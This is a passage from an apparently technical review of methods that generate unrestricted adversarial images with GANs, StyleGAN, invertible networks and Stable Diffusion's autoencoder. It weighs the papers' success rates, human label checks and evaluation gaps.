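The generator also has to keep its ordinary GAN loss low so that the images stay realistic, which conflicts with making them deceptive. The researchers measured this conflict by comparing the directions in which the two losses pushed the generator's parameters. A value of 1 means the same direction, −1 means opposite directions, and two random directions would rarely give a value more than 0.001 from zero. When they trained a generator from scratch on both losses, the value drifted towards −1, so steps that made the images more deceptive also made them less realistic.

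They reduced the conflict in three ways.

- They started from a finished generator, which made the two directions much less opposed.
- They multiplied the two losses together, after passing each through a function that flattens out once the loss is low enough. The generator then gains little by making a misclassified image even more misclassified.
- They used the combined loss in only about one training step in ten, and the ordinary GAN loss in the rest.

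On ImageNet, 40 steps of extra training were enough to make the classifier mislabel more than 99% of the images, compared with the roughly 100,000 steps needed to train BigGAN from scratch. Targeted attacks were harder, and after about 100 steps a little over 10% of the images got the chosen wrong label, such as "slug" or "orange".

The extra training lowered image quality, with the Inception score typically falling from 70 to 12. The best published score had been about 12 in mid-2017 and 52 in mid-2018. The researchers thought that longer training might restore some of the lost realism.

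The fall in Inception score may overstate the loss of image quality. The score is high when a pretrained classifier gives each image a confident label and the labels vary across images. Images made to fool one classifier can fool another, so the score could have dropped because the classifier used to compute it also labeled many of the images as slugs, making the labels less varied. People would have to look at the images to judge how much their quality fell.

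All the human-judged rates in the paper are for MNIST. Against Kolter and Wong's network, workers saw the requested digit in 80% of the misclassified images, up from 66% before the extra training. Against an ordinary network with no defence, the rate was 90%. Workers also failed to pick out the generated digit from among nine real ones 60% of the time for the ordinary network, compared with 50% for the defended one. For ImageNet, readers have only a few printed samples from which to judge how many pictures still showed the requested object. The paper therefore only partly answers the reviewer's question about ImageNet. It shows that a GAN can produce images that the classifier labels differently from the request, but no one checked their true labels.

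### Changing StyleGAN's style and noise

*Fine-grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* provides the best human evidence, from a search with StyleGAN. In this generator, a small network first converts the code into a second vector, and learned steps turn that vector into "style" numbers that adjust every layer. Each layer also receives random noise for fine detail. In a StyleGAN trained on bedrooms, the coarsest layers' styles set the camera's viewpoint, the middle layers' styles determine the furniture, and the finest layers' styles control colours and materials.

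The researchers started from a random StyleGAN picture and changed either its styles or its noise in small steps:

$$y \leftarrow y - \epsilon\,\text{sign}\left(\nabla_y J(F(g(y, \eta)), t)\right)$$

Here y is the styles, η the noise, g the generator, F the attacked classifier and J its loss. For an untargeted attack, t is the class the classifier considers least likely. The noise update follows the same rule with a larger step. For LSUN, the style step size ε was 0.004, and the attack stopped as soon as the classifier erred, on average after 6.8 steps for styles and 3.7 for noise. An average style attack therefore changed each style value by at most about 0.03. The loss doesn't penalize moving away from the starting point, but the attack took too few steps to move far.

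The pictures covered the ten LSUN scene categories plus cars and cats. For the label check, the researchers used 200 noise-based and 200 style-based images for each of these twelve classes. The majority vote of three workers was correct for 99.7% of the noise-based images and 98.7% of the style-based ones. Style changes are coarser and left a few images that workers couldn't recognise. Song and colleagues had rates of 84% to 92% on much simpler pictures.

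The label check included churches and towers among its twelve classes. The workers' majority label was wrong for about 38 of the 4,800 images. Even if all of these were churches or towers, they would make up less than 5% of the 800 images in those two classes, so people can tell generated churches from generated towers quite reliably. The doubt about Zhao and colleagues' altered photographs comes from what their search changed, and perhaps from the small size of the images.

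Workers also called the altered pictures real almost as often as the unaltered StyleGAN ones, which they called real about 75% of the time. The researchers showed workers 2,400 real photographs as well but don't report how many of those the workers called real, so we can't tell whether 75% is close to the rate for real photographs or well below it. The side-by-side test on MNIST measured something different, so its rates can't replace the missing figure.

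#### Was it the better generator?

Label keeping clearly improved between 2018 and 2019, but the generator wasn't the only thing that changed.

The scene classifier was easier to fool than those of Song and colleagues, which had adversarial training or certificates. It was an ordinary network that misclassified images after a handful of steps. The MNIST results in *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs* suggest how much a defence can matter, since the share of images that kept their label was ten points higher against an undefended network.

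The images were also more likely to belong to the intended class. StyleGAN takes no class as an input, so the researchers probably used a separate generator for each category. A generator trained only on bedrooms will seldom produce a kitchen, however far the search goes.

The paper reports one test against a defended classifier, using 400 noise-based and 400 style-based pictures of cars and cats. The defence, randomised smoothing, adds random noise to copies of an image and takes the most common answer. This certifies the prediction against small L2 changes. The defended ImageNet classifier was right on 63.1% of clean images, 37.8% of noise-based ones and 21.7% of style-based ones. The paper doesn't make clear whether the clean images were photographs or unaltered StyleGAN pictures, so some of the drop may come from the generator's style. As with the MNIST certificates, these results don't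 break the guarantee.

For faces, it is much less certain that the altered picture keeps its original label. The researchers also attacked a classifier that sorts high-resolution celebrity portraits into female and male. They noticed that the search had made some women's faces more masculine and had removed some men's beards. A classifier that changes its answer after such a change may be responding to the same features a person would. The problem is the same as with the tree and the tower, but here the pictures are sharp and convincing. The workers checked labels for scenes, cars and cats, but not for faces.

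The same gap appears in the attack on segmentation models, which label every pixel of a picture. The attack uses a generator that draws a scene from a map marking which pixels should be sky, grass and so on. Ten steps of the attack cut the share of pixels a model labelled correctly from 67.9% to 2.7%. The result assumes that the altered picture still matches the map, and no human check confirmed that it did.

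#### Training on the images

Adversarial training is another, indirect test of image quality. Training on realistic, correctly labelled images should improve a classifier's accuracy on ordinary pictures, while flawed or mislabelled images should reduce it. *Fine-grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* reports classifiers' accuracy on clean test images before and after adversarial training.

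| Training images | Dataset | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN attack | LSUN | 88.9% | 89.5% |
| StyleGAN attack | High-resolution CelebA faces | 95.7% | 96.2% |
| AC-GAN search by Song and colleagues | MNIST | 99.5% | 98.2% |
| AC-GAN search by Song and colleagues | SVHN | 97.8% | 96.4% |
| AC-GAN search by Song and colleagues | CelebA | 98.0% | 96.9% |

The direction of the results fits the idea that the newer images were better, but the gains are about half a point and the comparison favours the StyleGAN attack. To leave out unrealistic images, the researchers kept only StyleGAN images that fooled the classifier within ten steps. They mention no such filter for the AC-GAN images. Between 8% and 16% of the AC-GAN images show something other than the requested class, so a classifier trained on them without a label check learns some wrong labels, which alone could explain a loss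 of one point.

The researchers also used t-SNE to plot both sets of images alongside real high-resolution faces, and the AC-GAN images lay further from the real ones. This is weak evidence about the search, because the AC-GAN made 64-by-64-pixel faces and the real portraits were 1,024 by 1,024.

### Starting from a real photograph

Attacks that start from a real photograph face a further limit, because reconstruction error can change the classifier's prediction before the search begins. A better generator doesn't automatically remove this limit.

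Lin and colleagues measured how often this happens as part of their work on a defence that rebuilds each image with an inverter and then classifies the rebuilt version. The table shows a classifier's accuracy on the original unattacked test images, on versions rebuilt with the inverter plus 1,000 steps of adjustment, and on versions rebuilt with Defense-GAN, which adjusts random codes without an inverter.

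| Dataset | Original | Inverter and adjustment | Defense-GAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99% | 99% | 98% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 92% | 88% | 81% |
| CelebA | 97% | 93% | 89% |
| CIFAR-10 | 95% | 66% | 44% |

The classifier still recognises almost all digits after the generator rebuilds them. On CIFAR-10, it stops recognising at least 29 of every 100 photographs with the better rebuilding method and at least 51 with the other. A search like the one Zhao and colleagues proposed would count all of these as adversarial examples. People may still recognise some of the rebuilt pictures, and the classifier did err on those. But an error on the generator's rendering of a cat would be little evidence of how the classifier handles the original photograph.

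An attacker can discard the photographs whose rebuilt version gets a new label, as the boundary search on celebrity faces did. This removes the false successes but leaves only the photographs that are easy for the generator to rebuild. On CIFAR-10, this would discard about three in ten photographs.

StyleGAN makes inversion easier because an attacker can adjust its styles and noise as well as the original code. *Fine-grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* fitted the styles and noise to a real photograph by minimising perceptual distance, then ran the usual attack from there. It reports that the rebuilt pictures closely resembled the originals, especially for faces, but gives no measurement. The extra freedom can also make the fit too close for the attack to work, as sometimes happened in the boundary search on faces.

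The approach of Song and colleagues avoids the problem entirely by making images from scratch. This is its main practical advantage on hard pictures, but it also means the attack can't be used to study a particular photograph.

### Fidelity, ambiguous labels and the cost of checking

Of the three possible limits, cost explains the least. Song and colleagues collected some 280,000 answers from workers, five for each of about 56,000 digits. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, as SVHN does, so a set of targeted attacks on it would have needed the same number of answers, 45,000, which they could evidently have paid for.

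Cost has been a minor limit. *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs* gives it as the reason for checking the attack on only one of five certified MNIST networks. Checking ImageNet pictures may be less expensive than it looks, because a worker could answer whether a picture shows a slug instead of choosing among a thousand labels. Five answers on each of 2,000 images would total 10,000, a small fraction of the number collected for the digits.

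Automatic measures take less work but are poorly suited to evaluating these images. The survey by Guo and colleagues lists several that researchers use to judge whether people would notice an attack. Most compare an altered image with its original, but an image made from a random code has no original. The Fréchet distance doesn't need one because it compares whole sets of images, but it can't show that a picture of a church has become a picture of a tower.

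Ambiguous labels affected which datasets researchers chose more than they limited the search. They are the stated reason for leaving out CIFAR-10, and may be a good one at 32 by 32 pixels. The StyleGAN results suggest that ambiguity is less of a problem with larger pictures and distinct categories, since workers almost always agreed with the intended label. It is still a problem when classes blend into each other, as with female and male faces. A better generator may even make it worse there, because it can change a face gradually from one class to the other without leaving a visible flaw.

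The generator's fidelity was probably the largest limit on photographs in 2017 and 2018. The church and tower pictures, the poor ImageNet results of early AC-GANs and the CIFAR-10 inversion figures all support this. The StyleGAN results suggest that much of this limit had disappeared by 2019 for single categories, but they don't show how much of the improvement came from the generator. To measure that, someone would have to run the same search against the same classifier with an old generator and a new one, and ask people to label both sets of images, which none of these papers did.

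## Does the method need a GAN at all?

Zhao and colleagues noted that a variational autoencoder could replace the GAN, but said they chose GANs because autoencoders tend to give blurrier images. An autoencoder consists of two networks trained together, an encoder that compresses an image into a code and a decoder that rebuilds the image from that code. Training a variational autoencoder also pulls the codes towards a normal distribution, so a random code may decode into a plausible image.

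They had already used an autoencoder for English sentences, which can't change by tiny amounts as pixels can. The autoencoder turned each sentence into a continuous code, and a GAN learned the distribution of those codes. For images, *LatentPoison* (2017) reports that small changes to a variational autoencoder's code can change the predicted class. Stutz and colleagues used a hybrid of a variational autoencoder and a GAN in their gradient searches.

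A substitute for the GAN needs a compact code and a decoder that turns the code into an image. A decoder with a short code can make only a small share of all possible images, which keeps the search away from images that look like static. The decoder must be differentiable if the search follows gradients, and a search that starts from a real photograph also needs a way to encode it.

### Networks that run backwards exactly

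Bai and colleagues solved the encoding problem by searching inside a classifier that can run in reverse. Each block outputs y = x + r(x), its input plus a correction. If the correction always changes more slowly than the input, only one x can give each y, and repeated substitution finds it. For example, if r(x) = 0.5x and y = 3, the first guess for x is 3, and each new guess is 3 minus half the previous guess. The guesses run 3, 1.5, 2.25, 1.875 and approach 2.

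Ordinary classifiers throw information away in their last layers. Bai and colleagues replaced these layers with reversible ones, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 90.0%, compared with 91.4% for the original design. The network's output has 3,072 numbers, as many as a CIFAR-10 photograph. Ten of the output numbers are class scores, and the rest hold everything about the picture that the label doesn't depend on.

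Because the inversion is exact, a photograph's code decodes to the same photograph, so reconstruction error can't change the label before the search begins, as it can with a GAN and an inverter. Exact inversion also let Bai and colleagues examine adversarial images from three existing pixel attacks. They combined the original image's class scores with the adversarial image's leftover numbers, and vice versa, and ran the network backwards. Neither combination gave a sensible picture, so the pixel attacks had changed both parts in a coordinated way.

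Their own attacks are fast because they work only on the last layers. One sets the class scores so that a wrong class narrowly leads, then adjusts the remaining numbers to keep the internal representation as close as possible to the original. It always fools the network and runs about four times faster than projected gradient descent. Another adjusts the scores and the remaining numbers together and is 6.5 times faster, but the network still labelled 18.7% of the images correctly.

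Exact inversion requires a code as large as the image. Every possible array of pixels has a code, including static, so the code itself doesn't favour realistic pictures. Staying close to the original code doesn't help much either, since Bai and colleagues' attacks changed some images a great deal with a tiny step in the representation. This can happen because, if a block's correction can change at up to 0.9 times the rate of its input, reversing the block can magnify a change up to tenfold, and a deep network chains many blocks.

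Bai and colleagues judged the images by eye and ran no study with people. They describe four of the five pairs they show as almost indistinguishable and the fifth, a frog, as a failure. Their method also searches the classifier itself, so it can't directly attack anyone else's classifier.

### Stable Diffusion's autoencoder

*Latent Transfer Attack* (Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues, 2026) uses the autoencoder from Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, without retraining it. The autoencoder compresses a 256-by-256 colour image from 196,608 numbers to a code of 4,096. In Stable Diffusion, a diffusion model produces such a code and the autoencoder's decoder turns it into a picture. The attack leaves out the diffusion model.

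Their attacker can't query the target at all. The attacker searches against a stand-in classifier f whose parameters are known and hopes that the images will fool other classifiers too. The search starts from the code of a photograph x with correct label y and adjusts the code z to minimise

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{t}\left[\ell\left(f(t(\text{Dec}(z))),\, y\right)\right] + \lambda\, \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max\left(|\text{Dec}(z)_i - x_i| - \epsilon,\; 0\right)$$

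Here Dec is the decoder, ℓ is the classifier's loss, t is a random transformation, and n is the number of pixel values. The first term falls as the stand-in becomes less sure of the correct label. The second term has the same form as the hinge in Song and colleagues' search, but it limits changes to the pixels instead of the code. Shaar and colleagues set λ to 10 and ε to 16 of the 255 brightness levels.

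The search uses random transformations because the decoder's images are larger than the 224-by-224 images most of the classifiers accept, and an attack that works with one way of resizing may not work with another. At each of the 150 steps, the search averages the loss over four altered copies of the image. Each copy is resized to a random size between 224 and 288 pixels, using a random interpolation method, and cropped near the centre with a shift of up to 8 pixels.

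Every tenth step, the algorithm also smooths the code. It slightly blurs the difference between the current code and the photograph's original code, then adds the blurred difference to the original code. This removes isolated spikes that would show up as artefacts.

#### How well the images fooled other classifiers

Shaar and colleagues attacked 1,000 ImageNet photographs with three stand-ins and tested the results on nine classifiers, including four transformer-based ones, which process an image as a sequence of patches. They also tested five defences, some of which try to clean the image before classifying it. The table compares the attack's average success rates with those of the best of seven rival attacks. The averages over the nine classifiers include the stand-in itself.

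| Stand-in | Nine classifiers, latent attack | Nine classifiers, best rival | Five defences, latent attack | Five defences, best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 89.9% | 83.4% | 70.8% | 47.9% |
| ResNet-152 | 92.4% | 90.6% | 74.0% | 53.5% |
| VGG-16 | 98.4% | 79.3% | 87.5% | 53.2% |

With ResNet-50 as the stand-in, the gain came entirely from the transformers, where the attack succeeded 86.5% of the time, compared with 72.8% for the best rival. A pixel attack did better on each of the four other convolutional networks. Shaar and colleagues attribute this to the decoder turning changes in the code into broad, smooth changes in the picture, which affect different kinds of network alike, whereas pixel attacks produce fine speckle that works well on only one kind.

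Another likely reason is that their images changed more. With ResNet-50, the average signal-to-noise ratio between the adversarial image and the photograph was 22.3 decibels, so pixel values typically differed by about 20 brightness levels, which is impossible if every pixel stays within 16 levels of the original. The six rivals that work without a diffusion model scored 25 to 27 decibels, or about 11 to 14 levels. With VGG-16, where the latent attack did best, its typical difference was about 29 levels.

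The penalty is too weak to enforce the limit. If every pixel went 4 levels over, the loss would rise by only 0.16, which the search can easily offset by fooling the classifier a little more. When Shaar and colleagues varied the limit from 4 to 32 levels, the average success rate stayed between 89.5% and 89.9%.

Some of the difference comes from the autoencoder. Encoding and decoding a photograph changes it by about 13 levels even without an attack. On average, the classifiers misclassified 10.2% of these rebuilt photographs, though they may have misclassified some of the originals too. On CIFAR-10, inverting a GAN lowered a classifier's accuracy by at least 29 points. The datasets and classifiers differ, but Stable Diffusion's autoencoder evidently preserves far more of a photograph than GAN inversion does.

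Shaar and colleagues also tested the attack with parts switched on and off. Searching the code with no extras succeeded 96.8% of the time, and adding random transformations raised this to 98.1%. Adding only smoothing lowered it to 82.0% but kept the images closer to the originals by every automatic measure they used. The full attack, at 89.9%, is a compromise between success rate and similarity to the originals.

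#### What people saw

Eight people judged whether single images were original or modified. They called real photographs original 91.5% of the time and the latent attack's images 19.0% of the time. The rates for two pixel attacks were 19.2% and 11.5%. A competing attack that uses a diffusion model reached 57.0%, but it fooled the nine classifiers only 51.1% of the time.

So the smooth changes were about as noticeable as speckle. Shaar and colleagues fairly describe the study as small and able to show only a direction, but the gap between 91.5% and 19.0% is too wide to be due to chance. At these distortions the object is probably still recognisable in most photographs, but nobody checked this by asking participants what the images showed.

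### Adding the change to the original photograph

Khine, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, return to an attacker who sees only the predicted label. They make three criticisms of Latent-HSJA, the boundary search on celebrity faces, which assumes the same kind of attacker.

- A GAN's code has few dimensions compared with the image, so the search has few directions to move in and can stall before it gets close to the photograph.
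- Inverting the GAN loses fine texture and can alter what the picture shows.
- A GAN trained on faces can attack only face classifiers.

Latent-HSJA's own results support the first two, since its face similarity to the source hardly rose above 0.82 however many queries it used.

Khine and colleagues use an autoencoder and never show its output directly. Let x₀ be the photograph, z_s its code, z the code the search has reached, and G the decoder. The image they send to the classifier is

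$$x = x_0 + G(z) - G(z_s)$$

with pixel values clipped to the valid range. Suppose the photograph shows a brick wall and the decoder blurs the bricks. Both G(z) and G(z_s) are blurred in nearly the same way, so the blur mostly cancels out, and the sharp bricks in x₀ remain. When the search hasn't moved, the result is exactly the original photograph. Without this step, the autoencoder's images came out blurred and with distorted colours.

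They also claim that the formula doubles the dimensions available to the search, from k to as many as 2k, where k is the length of the code. Their proof concerns the differences between all possible pairs of decoded images. In an actual attack, the photograph fixes one member of the pair, G(z_s), so only z can vary and the search still has at most k dimensions. The formula does have a different advantage, which is that it shifts the decoder's images so that they include the original photograph.

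Like Latent-HSJA, the search moves from a code with a wrong label to the boundary and estimates which way the boundary faces. It makes this estimate with 30 small random changes in the first round and more in later ones. It then looks for the next boundary point along a semicircle from the current point to the photograph's code. Every point on that semicircle is at least as close to the photograph's code as the current point is, so the distance can't grow.

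For a targeted attack, the starting code comes from a photograph of the target class. If the image generated from that code doesn't get the target label, the method adjusts the code with up to 50 gradient steps. Khine and colleagues don't say which classifier supplies the gradients. If it is the classifier under attack, this step breaks their rule that the attacker sees only labels.

#### Queries compared with Latent-HSJA

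The table gives the perceptual distance between the adversarial face and the source, where lower is better.

| Queries | 307 celebrities, Latent-HSJA | 307 celebrities, Chords | Women and men, Latent-HSJA | Women and men, Chords |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.119 | 0.073 | 0.052 | 0.111 |
| 3,000 | 0.072 | 0.015 | 0.041 | 0.022 |
| 10,000 | 0.053 | 0.003 | 0.037 | 0.010 |

The newer method is clearly ahead from 3,000 queries on, but with 1,000 queries the GAN search did better at changing the predicted gender. The Latent-HSJA figures are identical to those that Na and colleagues published in 2022, so Khine and colleagues seem to have copied them instead of running the attack again. The two methods may therefore have been tested on different photographs and separately trained classifiers. The gap at 10,000 queries is probably too large for these differences to explain.

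Khine and colleagues used the same autoencoder, trained on ImageNet, for ImageNet images, photographs of places, and faces, which answers their third criticism. In targeted attacks on an ImageNet ResNet-50, they report changes six times smaller than those of a leading pixel attack. However, that pixel attack had barely improved in 10,000 queries, and their changes were about 1.7 times smaller than those of HopSkipJumpAttack. In untargeted attacks on a transformer, where any wrong label counts as success, a pixel attack made changes a little over half the size of theirs.

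No people judged these images. Khine and colleagues' claim that observers couldn't see the changes rests on automatic scores. It is believable for the untargeted attacks on ResNet-50, where 10,000 queries left an average difference of under 2 brightness levels. It is doubtful for targeted attacks with few queries. After 2,500 queries, the average perceptual distance on ResNet-50 was 0.242, about the same as for the images from Shaar and colleagues that people usually recognised as modified. (Different versions of the measure give somewhat different values, so the match is only rough.)

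### A changed photograph or a new picture

The size of the code doesn't separate GANs from autoencoders.

| Search space | Numbers in the code | Numbers in the image |
|---|---|---|
| GAN for digits (Zhao and colleagues) | 64 | 784 |
| StyleGAN2 for faces (Na and colleagues) | 9,216 | 3,145,728 |
| Stable Diffusion's autoencoder (Shaar and colleagues) | 4,096 | 196,608 |
| Invertible network (Bai and colleagues) | 3,072 | 3,072 |

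Stable Diffusion's autoencoder compresses images more heavily than the digit GAN does, but its decoder turns a random code into a formless texture, so the system needs a diffusion model to supply the codes. A GAN doesn't need one because it learns to turn almost any code from its normal distribution into a picture of the right kind.

Both autoencoder attacks therefore have to start from a photograph and stay near it. This makes the label easier to trust, because the photograph already has one and the search changes the image only moderately. But the errors they find are similar to those that pixel attacks find. Song and colleagues wanted errors on pictures far from any existing image, which requires a model that can generate a new 7 or a new church. A diffusion model could do that as well as a GAN.

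Searching an autoencoder's code also produces different kinds of changes. Each number in Stable Diffusion's code mainly affects one small patch of the picture, so the search can adjust shading and texture almost anywhere but cannot easily lengthen a stroke or narrow a building. The resulting images may fool more classifiers, but people can learn less from them than from the changes of stroke and shape that Zhao and colleagues wanted, because a faint, smooth stain across a photograph is little more informative than speckle.
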